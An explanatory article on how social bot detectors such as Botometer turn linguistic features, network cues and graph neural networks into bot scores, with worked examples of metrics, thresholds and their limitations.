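# Bot detection from language and network cues: how the two are weighted, what each adds, and what the resulting probability means

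## What is a bot score, and what is it supposed to measure?

Bot detection uses an account's public data to judge whether software is running it. Detectors usually produce a bot score, often between 0 and 1. A higher score means the account looks more like the bots in the detector's training data. Many detectors compute the score from the language of the account's posts and from its communication neighbourhood, which consists of the accounts it retweets, mentions, replies to or follows and those that do the same to it. Most of the research concerns Twitter, now X, because Twitter long gave researchers free access to its data. The most widely used detector is Botometer, a public service of Indiana University. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, counted about 250 million queries to Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023, nearly all from researchers and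 developers checking accounts in bulk.

### Automation, deception and coordination

A social bot is a social media account that software controls fully or in part. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) recommends this definition because automation is an objective property of an account. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) uses an older, narrower definition, in which a social bot also interacts with people while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), a typology of the field's terms, notes that definitions often require a bot to mimic human users. The narrower definition is awkward to apply, because Ferrara and colleagues count simple news feeds as benign bots even though such feeds hardly emulate people.

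Many bots are harmless, and some are useful. The Twitter account @big_ben_clock posted every hour in imitation of the bell. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,389 Reddit bots into 18 types, including moderators and utility bots. Reddit's official moderation bot alone has posted more than 600 million comments. The sample leans towards benign bots because it includes only accounts that had received at least ten "good bot" or "bad bot" votes from Reddit users, and covert bots may delete their accounts before they collect that many. A detector that gives a harmless bot a high score is still correct, because it has detected automation, which need not involve deception. People can also deceive others without automation, for example by running a dozen false identities by hand.

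Partly automated accounts, or cyborgs, are harder to classify. Software does some of the posting and a person steps in when needed, perhaps to avoid detection. Under the broad definition a cyborg is a bot, so an evaluator who labels cyborgs as human will count false alarms that only reflect a different definition. Cresci and colleagues accuse some of Botometer's critics of doing this, for instance by labelling accounts that automatically post news headlines as human. Two of the group, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped to build Botometer, so they are hardly neutral, but the point about definitions holds regardless. Cresci and colleagues prefer graded scores to yes-or-no labels because automation comes in degrees.

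Coordination is also separate from automation, since people can act together towards a shared end without software. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared Twitter accounts' Botometer scores with a measure of how closely the accounts acted together. The two were almost uncorrelated, with somewhat higher scores in only one of the communities. This result applies only to Botometer's score and does not show whether a better measure of automation would track coordination. But some gap is to be expected, because Botometer scores accounts one at a time, and coordinated accounts may look ordinary individually. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), a review, urges researchers to look for suspicious coordination whatever the nature of the individual accounts.

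### From labelled accounts to a score

Botometer and most of its rivals use supervised learning, which means they learn from accounts that people have already labeled as bot or human. Botometer's early examples came from a honeypot, a set of Twitter accounts that a team at Texas A&M University set up in 2011 to post gibberish. The team reasoned that no human would want to follow these accounts, and found thousands of bots among the followers. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, trained their first model on about 15,000 of these bots and 16,000 human accounts.

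The honeypot had caught simple, older bots. To reach newer kinds, Varol and colleagues drew 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range and, with four volunteers, labelled all 3,000 by hand. The annotators saw examples of bots and humans but got no precise instructions. When two of them judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time on average. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with the annotators 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Varol and colleagues took these figures as grounds for high confidence in the labels. That seems generous, although their sample contained far more borderline accounts than a typical sample of Twitter would. Because the model learns to reproduce its labels, a bot score measures how closely an account resembles those that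 somebody labelled as bots, whatever later steps are applied to the score.

Next, a program turns each account into a list of numbers, called features. The 2017 system fetched up to 200 of an account's latest tweets and up to 100 tweets mentioning it. It then computed 1,150 features in six classes: the account's profile, the traits of its contacts, the structure of its retweet and mention networks, the timing of its activity, the wording of its posts, and their sentiment.

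A classifier then learns which combinations of features go with which label. Varol and colleagues tried several kinds and got the best results from a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. A decision tree classifies an account through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether the account is less than 90 days old and then whether more than half its posts are retweets. During training, the program chooses the question at each point that best separates bots from humans, judged by how mixed the resulting groups are. If a share *p* of a group are bots, its Gini impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the group is all of one kind and 0.5 when it is half and half. Usually, the program grows each tree from a different random sample of the training accounts and considers only a few randomly chosen features for each question, so the trees differ and their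 individual errors partly cancel.

The forest in the 2017 system had 100 trees. Each tree classified a new account as "bot" or "human", and the raw score was the share of trees that chose "bot", so 70 trees choosing "bot" gave a score of 0.7.

A score of 0.7 measures how far the trees agree, which is different from a 70% chance that the account is a bot, although the developers' 2017 paper describes the score as representing the likelihood that the user is a bot. Trees can agree even when the evidence is weak. Suppose that 60% of the training accounts with a certain profile are bots, and that nothing else in the data distinguishes them from the humans who share it. Any tree that has learned this correctly will vote "bot" on such an account, so the score could be 1.0 even though 40% of these accounts are human. The score also depends on the share of bots in the training data. Roughly half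 of the accounts in the honeypot data were bots, while Varol and colleagues estimated the share among active English-language Twitter accounts at between 9% and 15%.

*Botometer 101*, a tutorial for social scientists (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), explains that an account with a raw score of 0.7 is more bot-like than an account with 0.3. The 0.7 does not mean that the account has a 70% chance of being a bot, or that it is "70% bot".

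### Thresholds and errors

Turning a bot score into a yes or no also requires a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. The threshold determines which errors the detector makes, and researchers measure those errors in several ways. An invented example with 100 accounts, 20 of them bots, can illustrate these measures.

| Bot score | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 | 2 |
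| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 3 | 22 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 1 | 50 |
| All accounts | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector calls 24 accounts bots. Sixteen of them are bots and eight are human.

- The false positive rate is the share of humans wrongly called bots: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of accounts called bots that are bots: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of all bots that the detector finds: 16 of 20, or 80%.
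- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many humans are mislabeled as bots. Here the false positive rate is 10%, because 10% of the humans get the label "bot", but 33% of the accounts with that label are human, so precision is 67%. Even *Botometer 101* mistakenly uses "false positive rate" for the share of accounts labeled "bot" that are human.

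With a higher threshold, the detector makes fewer false positives but misses more bots. At 0.75, the false positive rate falls to 2.5% and precision rises to 83%, but the detector finds only half of the bots and F1 drops to 0.63.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, and it does not depend on a threshold. The table allows 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairings of a bot with a human. The bot scores higher in 1,448 of them, counting each pair in the same band as half, so the AUC is 0.905. Random scores would give about 0.5. Papers on Botometer often call this figure "accuracy", and Ferrara and colleagues reported a detection accuracy above 95% that was an AUC. An AUC of 95% does not mean that the detector labels 95 accounts in 100 correctly. The detector in the table labels 88 correctly at a threshold of 0.5, and one that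 labelled every account human would get 80 right.

Two more terms help interpret a score for a given population. The base rate is the share of bots among the accounts under study, which is 20% in the table. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so with perfect calibration, 70% of the accounts given a 70% probability of being bots are bots.

Botometer has no standard threshold. Varol and colleagues chose the threshold that classified the most labelled accounts correctly, but at an optimal threshold they still misclassified 15% of humans as bots and missed 11% of bots. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used 0.43 because agreement with the labels in a hand-coded sample of 206 accounts peaked near that value. Elmas reports results at 0.2 and 0.8, following a convention of trusting only scores near the ends of the scale.

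A threshold that suits one kind of bot can also fail on another. In the 2017 data, human accounts clustered around 0.1 and the honeypot bots around 0.9, but the newer, hand-labelled bots clustered around 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would catch most of the honeypot bots but miss many of the hand-labelled ones. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter by the Botometer team, advises researchers to compare whole distributions of scores where they can, and otherwise to repeat the analysis at several thresholds.

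### Botometer from 2014 to 2026

Botometer opened in May 2014 as BotOrNot, the first public tool of its kind for Twitter. As described above, the first two versions used one random forest and showed users its raw vote share. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) presented version 3, which had new training data, new features and calibrated scores. Because users had kept reading the raw score as a percentage, the website also began to show scores from 0 to 5. By then the service was handling over a quarter of a million requests a day.

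Human accounts behave rather alike, but a spam bot and a fake follower (an account that exists to pad somebody's follower count) have little in common. Version 4 therefore switched to one forest for humans and one for each type of bot, and it bases the final score on the forest with the strongest result. Suppose the human forest gives an account 0.3, which counts as 0.7 in favour of "human", while the spam forest gives 0.4 and the fake-follower forest gives 0.9. The fake-follower result is the strongest, so its 0.9 is calibrated to produce the final score. In tests on its own collection of labelled accounts, version 4 reached an AUC of 0.99. Scores from different versions are usually not comparable, which matters when comparing older studies.

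Alongside version 4, the team released BotometerLite to score accounts faster, using only the profile data Twitter attached to every tweet. Twitter's limits allowed version 4 to check at most 43,200 accounts a day with one access key, compared with about 8.6 million for BotometerLite. Because each stored tweet includes a copy of the profile from that time, BotometerLite can also score accounts from old archives. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat less accurate than version 4.

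All of this depended on Twitter's data. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Elmas, the public was still making about 520 checks a day in June 2023, but none by early July.

The service came back in 2024 as Botometer X, which is mainly an archive. According to the *Botometer X Python API* documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), its scores come from data collected before June 2023. A user who looks up an account gets the old score and the date it was calculated. According to the university's catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, users can also get new scores if they bring the data themselves, which few people outside well-funded research groups can now do for X. The archived scores all come from the BotometerLite model, so they don't reflect what an account wrote or whom it talked to, except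 as shown in its profile.

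## Which cues does a detector read in a user's posts?

A detector can measure the text of an account's posts in two main ways. The older way is to count things a researcher chose in advance, such as adjectives or emoticons. The newer way is to run each post through a language model, which turns it into a long list of numbers. Both kinds of measurement are linguistic features.

### Hand-built features

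Varol and colleagues published the full list of features used by Botometer's 2017 system. The system first labels the words in a post by part of speech. It tracks nine kinds: verbs, nouns, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, interjections, modal auxiliaries ("should"), pre-determiners ("all" in "all the people") and question words such as "who". For each kind, it records their number and their share of the post's words. It also records the post's length in words and its word entropy, a measure of variety. In *BotOrNot*, Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) trained a separate classifier on each class of features, so users of the website could see a score for content alone next to the overall score.

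Sentiment scores come from lists of words that people have rated for how pleasant they are (valence), how exciting they are (arousal) and how much they suggest being in control (dominance). A post's arousal score is a weighted average of the arousal ratings of its listed words. Botometer also used a list of happiness ratings, a measure of positive against negative wording, and counts of happy and sad emoticons. These methods are crude, since a simple word list counts the "happy" in "not happy" as positive and misses sarcasm.

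The detector in *Exploring social bots* (2024) uses punctuation, capital letters and several readability formulas, such as Flesch reading ease, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how easy a text is to read. The review *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) adds the mix of topics an account writes about.

### From single posts to an account

An account may have 200 posts, each with its own adjective count, but the classifier needs the same number of inputs for every account. Botometer therefore reduced each set of values to eight summary statistics: minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and entropy. It took 20 measurements per post (two for each of nine parts of speech, plus length and word entropy), which gave 160 content features per account.

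Word entropy is a good one to work through. If *p* is the share of a text's words that are a particular word, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

summed over all the different words in the text. A post of four different words has an entropy of 2 bits, and a post that repeats one word four times has an entropy of 0.

Two invented accounts each have four posts totalling 16 words. The repetitive account posts "win free phone now" and "win free phone today", then repeats both. The varied account posts "train delayed", "home finally", "anyone watching tonight's match" and "my sister just burnt another cake, poor thing".

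Across all its posts, the repetitive account uses three words four times each and two words twice each. Its entropy is 3 × ¼ × 2 + 2 × ⅛ × 3 = 2.25 bits. The varied account never repeats a word, so its entropy is 4 bits, the maximum for 16 words.

Botometer's list, however, specifies the entropy of words within each tweet. Each of the repetitive posts has an entropy of 2 bits, while the varied posts have 1, 1, 2 and 3 bits. The eight statistics are then:

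| Statistic of the per-post entropies | Repetitive account | Varied account |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 1.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.83 |
| Skewness (how lopsided the values are) | undefined | 0.49 |
| Kurtosis (how much extreme values matter) | undefined | 1.63 |
| Entropy of the values themselves | 0 | 1.5 |

The mean is misleading here. It is higher for the repetitive account because the varied account wrote some very short posts. The standard deviation separates the two much better, since only the repetitive account has the same value every time. Detectors therefore compute several statistics, although Varol and colleagues found a lot of redundancy among them, especially in the content and sentiment classes.

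### A detector that uses only text

Per-post measurements can still miss repetition, because a bot can send the same sentence a hundred times, however varied its wording. Clark, Williams and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* by comparing an account's posts with each other. Their detector uses three features, all taken from the text.

The first cue is the average dissimilarity between pairs of posts. For two posts with *a* and *b* characters, it is (*a* + *b* − 2*L*) ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *L* is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both posts, with gaps allowed. For "win free phone now" and "win free phone today", *L* is 16 and the dissimilarity is 6 ÷ 38, or 0.16. For "train delayed" and "home finally", the dissimilarity is 0.68.

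The second feature is how quickly a person's rate of using new words falls as they write more. Clark and colleagues modelled this rate as proportional to *n*^(−γ), where *n* is the number of different words used so far, and estimated γ for each account. Bots that fill in templates have a limited vocabulary, and their rate declines differently from a human's. The third feature is the average number of links per post.

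Clark and colleagues took the 1,000 most active accounts from a sample of geotagged tweets from April to July 2014. Two people read each account's posts and labelled it automated if they noticed any automation. They labelled about 750 accounts human. The humans had similar values on all three features while the bots varied widely, so the detector learned only the human pattern. It flagged accounts too many standard deviations from the human average.

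With 400 posts per account, the detector classified 90.3% of the automated accounts and 95.2% of the human ones correctly. These figures are probably too high, because Clark and colleagues had tuned the cut-offs on the same 1,000 accounts. The labels also came from reading the posts, so a bot with convincing posts would have been mistaken for a human by both the readers and the detector, and the error would have counted as a correct classification.

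On the honeypot data that Botometer also used, the detector found 86% of the bots but wrongly flagged 22% of the humans. Clark and colleagues blamed the labels, because the "humans" in that collection were accounts that Twitter had not suspended, and Twitter permits some bots. When they relabelled 1,000 of the accounts by hand, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96. Their explanation is plausible, but the new labels again came from people looking for automation in text. All of this work predates bots that can use a large language model to write every post from scratch.

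### Different bots, different cues

The most useful text features depend on what a bot is for. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, trained decision trees to tell three types of bot apart and listed the five most informative features for each. The text features on those lists were:

| Type of bot | Text features in the top five, with rank |
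|---|---|
| Traditional spambots, which advertise products | Standard deviation of adjective frequency (1), word entropy (3) |
| Social spambots, which often support or attack politicians | Entropy of arousal scores (1), mean adjective frequency (3), word entropy (5) |
| Fake followers | Mean happiness score (5) |

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues explain that advertisements contain many adjectives and that political bots use emotional language. For fake followers, the most important cue was the ratio of accounts followed to followers.

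The explanations make sense, but the ranking supports them only weakly. It does not show whether spambots use more or fewer adjectives, and the top feature is how much adjective use varies between posts, not how high it is. The trees were also used to separate bots from other bots, and a feature that separates spambots from fake followers may not separate either from people.

A cue can point the opposite way from what researchers expect. Inuwa-Dutse, Bello and Korkontzelos (2018), in *Lexical analysis of automated accounts on Twitter*, found that bots used more emoticons than humans in every dataset they examined, though they had expected the reverse. Among accounts with many followers, bots also scored higher on their measure of lexical diversity, again contrary to their expectation. This may be because large organisations automate accounts that cover many subjects. *Hybrid-MELAu*, which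 describes a detector built on 17 linguistic features, also reports higher median lexical diversity in bots, so it is unsafe to treat low diversity as a sign of a bot.

Used alone, the features of Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues gave an AUC of about 0.65 on two existing datasets and 0.87 on 200 accounts the team had collected. Those 200 accounts were clear cases, which are easier to separate. The team chose humans who exchanged replies with organisations such as universities, and identified bots by signs such as posts made up mostly of links and hashtags.

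### Embeddings from language models

With a language model, a detector's designers don't have to choose the cues by hand. Many detectors use RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words in a very large collection of text. It turns each post into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Posts with similar content or phrasing tend to get similar lists.

Later detectors often use RoBERTa the way *BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) did. *BotRGCN* computed an embedding for each of an account's tweets and averaged the embeddings, number by number, into one list for the account. A further layer, trained on labelled accounts, then converted the average into a shorter list that is more useful for finding bots. It treated the account's profile description in the same way but kept it separate.

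Unlike counts, the embedding takes context into account, so "not happy" and "happy" can get different values. It can also pick up patterns that no researcher thought to count. But its individual numbers have no names, so it is hard to tell what made an account look like a bot.

Averaging also loses information. Suppose one of the numbers ran from 0 for everyday chat to 1 for a scam advertisement. A bot with 95 ordinary posts and five scams would average 0.05, and so would a person whose posts all sounded slightly promotional and scored 0.05 each. Their standard deviations would differ (0.22 against 0), but a detector that keeps only the mean can't use that difference. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes newer bots that mix their posts in this way, diluting malicious tweets with ones stolen from real users.

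One response is to compare a user's posts with each other, as Clark and colleagues did, but by meaning. *BIC* (2022) did this and found that advanced bots' posts were less consistent than humans' posts, while traditional bots kept posting similar rubbish. Either too much or too little similarity can therefore be a sign of a bot.

In *Making Twitter Safer*, Sumaila, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2020) joined all of an account's tweets into one text, represented each word by an embedding, and searched the text with filters that respond to patterns three to five words long. The model keeps only the strongest response of each filter instead of averaging, so one distinctive phrase can affect the result even among hundreds of ordinary ones. Adding three measures of similarity between tweets raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.889 on about 2,000 of Botometer's hand-labelled accounts. On the older honeypot bots,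 it rose only from 0.984 to 0.986. The model also used some profile data, so these figures are not for text alone.

How well RoBERTa detects bots from text alone depends heavily on the dataset. In 2022, Feng, Tan and colleagues found that it classified about 97% of accounts correctly on collections from 2015 and 2017, but only 72% on TwiBot-22, their new collection of a million Twitter accounts. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, measured an AUC of 0.75 for a text-only RoBERTa detector on TwiBot-22.

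### Posts in other languages

Most of these measurements assume that the posts are in English. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019), a study of Arabic tweets, points out that Botometer computed content and sentiment features for accounts in any language, but that these features were meaningful only for English. For example, an English sentiment list would treat the German word "die", which means "the", as a word about death.

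The classifier then receives wrong numbers that look like ordinary ones. Varol and colleagues chose their hand-labelled accounts from users whose profiles indicated English, and found that their models tended to give high bot scores to people who tweet in several languages. They do not explain why, but one likely reason is that switching languages makes the measurements jump from post to post, which few of the humans in the training data would have shown. These false positives fall on a particular group of people, so adding accounts to a study will not average them out.

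To address this, the team added a second classifier that ignores the language-dependent features. Later versions of Botometer reported its result as a "universal" score next to the "English" one. Researchers have used the universal score for Arabic accounts and, in *The Impact of Disinformation on a Controversial Debate on Social Media* (2021), for Italian ones. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also switched to a version without English-based features when they tested Botometer on German accounts.

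The universal score leaves out whatever the text could have contributed. *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter* (2022) chose the English score for this reason, describing it as more accurate for accounts that tweet mainly in English. Neither score is clearly the better choice for someone who writes half their posts in English and half in Spanish, because the English score may misread the Spanish posts and the universal score doesn't use the wording of any post.

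Dropping the text features does not make a detector equally accurate in every language either. The detector still learns how to interpret the remaining features from its training accounts, most of which tweeted in English, and people in different countries may differ in how often they retweet or when they post. Yang and colleagues, in their 2024 handbook chapter, acknowledge that accuracy declines for accounts in other languages. By contrast, *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) infers that the universal score is accurate from the fact that a separate language-independent model classified about 95% of accounts correctly. That figure applies to the universal score only if the two are equivalent.

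Some researchers leave out posts or accounts that their tools cannot handle. Sumaila and colleagues deleted all non-English tweets and kept only accounts with more than 20 tweets left. *Out of the Shadows* (2021), a study of Twitter accounts linked to the hacker collective Anonymous, scored only accounts with English tweets and got scores for 27,059 of 33,820, leaving out a fifth. Excluding accounts this way avoids meaningless scores, but the results then describe only the English-speaking part of the network.

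Embeddings alone do not solve the problem, since the standard RoBERTa model was also trained on English text. A multilingual model can represent non-English posts better, but the detector would still need labelled bots and humans who write in those languages.

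## Which cues does it read in the accounts around a user?

Many detectors also examine the accounts a user communicates with, called its neighbours. Some of these network features describe who is linked to whom and how often they interact. Others describe the neighbours themselves, such as how old their accounts are or which languages they use. Botometer's 2017 system computed both kinds with hand-written rules. Later detectors mostly use graph neural networks, which learn from labelled accounts which information about the neighbours to use.

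### Networks built from recent posts

Varol and colleagues built their networks from the same small sample they used for the other features, which consisted of the account's recent posts and recent posts mentioning it. In the retweet and mention networks, the nodes are users, and each link points in the direction the information travels, from the author to the user who retweets or is mentioned. In the hashtag network, the nodes are hashtags, and two hashtags share a link if they appear in the same post. A link's weight is the number of times the interaction occurred.

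In an invented mention network, Ana mentions Ben in three posts and Carla in one, and Ben mentions both Ana and Carla in one post. This gives four links: Ana to Ben (weight 3), Ana to Carla (1), Ben to Ana (1) and Ben to Carla (1).

- Density is the share of possible links that exist. Three users can have 3 × 2 = 6 directed links, so the density is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.
- Clustering is the share of pairs of a user's contacts who also have a link to each other. Ana has one such pair, Ben and Carla, and they do, so her clustering coefficient is 1.
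- Weighted degree, also called strength, is the total weight of a user's links. Ana's outgoing strength is 4 and her incoming strength is 1.

The network around a spam bot that mentions four strangers once each has 4 of 20 possible links, a density of 0.2. Its clustering coefficient is 0 because the four strangers don't mention each other. In the retweet network, links run from an author to the people who retweet that author, so outgoing strength measures popularity. Each user in the network has their own strength and clustering values, so the system reduces these to the same eight summary statistics it used for text.

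These networks are much smaller than the real ones. If Ben and Carla talk every day without mentioning Ana, none of those conversations appear in her network. Varol and colleagues acknowledge that having so little data adds noise to the features.

### The traits of a user's contacts

For the second kind of feature, the 2017 system sorted contacts into four groups: people the user retweets, people the user mentions, people who retweet the user and people who mention the user. It recorded each contact's account age, time zone, follower count, number of accounts followed, number of tweets and profile description length. Eight statistics for each trait in each group, plus a few extra measurements, make about 200 features. One extra is the share of contacts who never changed the default profile settings, which accounts made in bulk often leave in place.

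Two of the other extra features, the number of languages among the contacts and the entropy of those languages, are linguistic. The entropy is 0 if all the contacts use the same language. The hashtag network also comes entirely from the wording of posts. Removing a detector's "text features" in an experiment may therefore leave some linguistic evidence in place, and a detector that doesn't use what a person writes may still treat them as unusual if they have friends in two countries.

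### Do bots keep company with bots?

Neighbours are useful evidence only if bots and humans tend to have different ones. Varol and colleagues looked for homophily, the tendency of similar accounts to connect. They scored about 14 million active accounts and compared the scores of accounts that followed, retweeted or mentioned each other.

Accounts with low scores mostly followed each other. Somewhat more sophisticated bots, with scores around 0.5, also followed these low-scoring accounts. Accounts with scores above 0.8, which the team called simple bots, mostly followed other bots and had bots as followers. Some also had human followers, for example because people follow automated news feeds.

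Simple bots tended to retweet each other but to mention more sophisticated bots. Humans retweeted bots but rarely mentioned them, and sophisticated bots retweeted humans without mentioning them. Varol and colleagues suggested that the sophisticated bots might be unable to hold a meaningful exchange. They wrote this before bots could use large language models to write replies.

The team also measured reciprocity, the share of accounts a user follows that follow back, and found it was higher for humans. For most simple bots it was below 0.2, perhaps because they followed people at random, but a small group had values near 1 and might belong to botnets whose members follow each other.

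These results are partly circular. The model that produced the scores already used the traits of each account's contacts, so an account could score higher just because it interacted with bot-like accounts. Some of the homophily may therefore come from the detector.

Labelled accounts avoid this particular problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BotSCL*, counted links within and between the two classes in TwiBot-22 and its smaller predecessor, TwiBot-20. Their figures imply the following shares of bots:

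| Collection and type of contact | Bots among humans' contacts | Bots among bots' contacts |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20, followers | 19% | 29% |
| TwiBot-20, accounts followed | 66% | 75% |
| TwiBot-22, followers | 12% | 17% |
| TwiBot-22, accounts followed | 4% | 6% |

Bots in these collections have many human contacts, but in every row they have more bot contacts than humans do, which shows slight homophily. In TwiBot-22, about 14% of all accounts are bots, yet bots make up a far smaller share of the accounts that either group follows, probably because popular accounts are mostly human. Wu and colleagues conclude that bots actively seek out humans, which would help them avoid detection, but a bot that follows celebrities isn't necessarily trying to hide.

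The TwiBot-20 rows also show why the type of link matters. In that collection, it is normal for a human to follow mostly bots but unusual to be followed mostly by them. The figures cover only links between two labelled accounts, and TwiBot-20 has labels for fewer than 12,000 of its roughly 230,000 accounts.

### How a graph neural network uses neighbours

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each account, which can include text embeddings and profile data. It then updates the lists in rounds, a process called message passing. GraphSAGE, a widely used design, can do this as follows:

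1. For each account, average the neighbours' lists, number by number.
2. Combine that average with the account's own list, using weights learned from labelled accounts.
3. Repeat with the updated lists. After two rounds, an account's list also reflects its contacts' contacts, because the contacts' own lists already include them.
4. Convert the final list into a bot score.

In BotRGCN, Feng and colleagues gave each type of link its own weights, because following somebody and being followed tell a detector different things. One round of the update is

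*x*′ = Θ₀*x* + Θ₁*m*₁ + Θ₂*m*₂,

where *x* is the account's current list, *m*₁ is the average list of the accounts it follows and *m*₂ is the average list of its followers. Each Θ is a table of learned weights. Because the lists include text embeddings, the averages describe how the neighbours write as well as who they are. Feng and colleagues got better results with two rounds than with other numbers of rounds.

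A simple case has one number per account, one type of link and equal weights. Suppose a user scores 0.2 on some bot-like trait and has four neighbours that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. The neighbours' mean is 0.7, so the user's new value is (0.2 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.45.

If the user is human, the contacts have more than doubled the value without any change in the user's own behaviour. This could happen to a journalist who follows bots to study them, or to a supporter of a football club that has automated fan accounts.

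The same averaging can hide a bot. An account with a value of 0.8 whose neighbours average 0.1 also ends up at (0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.45. The update makes two accounts identical that were easy to tell apart before. Further rounds make this worse. In *Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Network for Social Bot Detection*, Pi, Xian and colleagues describe how deep networks blend bots with humans in this way, and add that direct links between bots are scarce.

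Real detectors learn their weights and use many numbers per account, so they can do better than this. BotRGCN, for example, could learn to give little weight to the accounts a user follows. But it applies the same weights to every neighbour of a given type, so it can't give three of a user's contacts less weight than a fourth of the same type.

### Methods for mixed neighbourhoods

One remedy is to process the account's own features separately from the average. Qian and colleagues do this because averaging may dilute those features, and then place the two results side by side. The human in the example becomes the pair (0.2, 0.7) and the bot (0.8, 0.1), so later layers can still distinguish them. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) similarly uses a second encoder that ignores the graph. It also reports that networks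 designed for mixed neighbourhoods generally outperform those that assume homophily.

BotSCL instead calculates separate weights for each neighbour from the two accounts' lists. Every number in the list gets its own weight between −1 and 1, which makes the account more like its neighbour if positive and less like it if negative.

In the example, suppose the weights are −0.5 for the three bot-like neighbours and 0.5 for the human-like one. The weighted values are −0.45, −0.40, −0.45 and 0.10, which average −0.3. Adding this to the user's own 0.2 gives −0.1, so the bot-like contacts now push the user's value further from the bots'. With weights of −0.5, the bot with neighbours at 0.1 would fall from 0.8 to 0.75, and the gap between the two accounts would grow from 0.6 to 0.85.

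To teach the model when a weight should be negative, Wu and colleagues trained it to give similar lists to accounts with the same label and different lists to accounts with different labels, wherever the accounts are in the network. Removing the negative weights lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on both collections, but it lowered F1 on TwiBot-22 from 61.5% to 53.4%.

Edge-confidence methods remove or discount doubtful links before the averaging. *Dispelling the Fake* (2024) introduced a module that estimates each link's reliability from the two accounts it joins, and tested it as an add-on to six kinds of graph neural network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RABot*, use a simpler rule:

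1. A small classifier estimates how bot-like each of the two accounts is.
2. The link's similarity is 1 minus the difference between the two estimates.
3. The detector drops the link if the similarity is below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and changes during training according to how well the model is doing.

If the values in the example are the classifier's estimates, the links to the three bot-like neighbours have similarities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the detector drops them. Only the neighbour at 0.2 remains, and the user stays at 0.2. Without this filter, RABot's accuracy fell by about 1.2 percentage points on average. The filter also worked better than removing the same share of links at random.

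However, filtering can discard useful evidence. If the user at 0.2 is really a bot whose posts and profile look human, its three bot-like contacts were the best evidence against it, and the filter has removed them. Because bots imitate humans, Zhang and colleagues compare a trained classifier's estimates instead of the raw features, but this helps only as far as the classifier can detect the imitation. *TRUST* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk by estimating how uncertain the model's prediction is for each account. It gives provisional labels only to accounts with fairly certain predictions, then cuts links between accounts with different labels. A confident but wrong prediction would still lead it to cut the wrong links.

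An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports all these methods. They gradually removed the links between bots and humans from the two TwiBot collections, and the accuracy of four existing detectors rose steadily. With all such links gone, the four performed almost equally well. But the experimenters needed the labels to choose which links to remove, and once an account is linked only to accounts of its own class, its neighbours reveal that class. The experiment shows that cross-class links confuse these detectors, but it provides little evidence of how much a filter can gain without the labels. Some filters also add links. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes one that connects similar users who had no link before.

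### Scores that other people can change

*Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (Ran, Xiao and Xu, 2025) describes a method that scores an account using only the pattern of links around it and the labels of nearby accounts, ignoring its posts and profile. The method counts small patterns of three accounts, such as a user with one bot and one human neighbour, and estimates how strongly each pattern points to a bot. It then multiplies these estimates as if the patterns were independent.

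A simplified calculation with the TwiBot-22 figures shows how much depends on that assumption. About 16.6% of bots' followers are bots, compared with 12.0% of humans' followers, so each bot follower multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by about 1.4. Ten bot followers would multiply them by about 26, before counting any human followers. But one operator may run all ten and have made a single decision to follow the account, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

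Botometer's 2017 system used up to 100 recent posts mentioning the user, and the traits of the accounts that wrote them. The user may have had no part in these mentions. Anybody with enough new accounts could fill the sample by mentioning the user 100 times, which would change the user's features and possibly the score, and the user could do little to prevent it.

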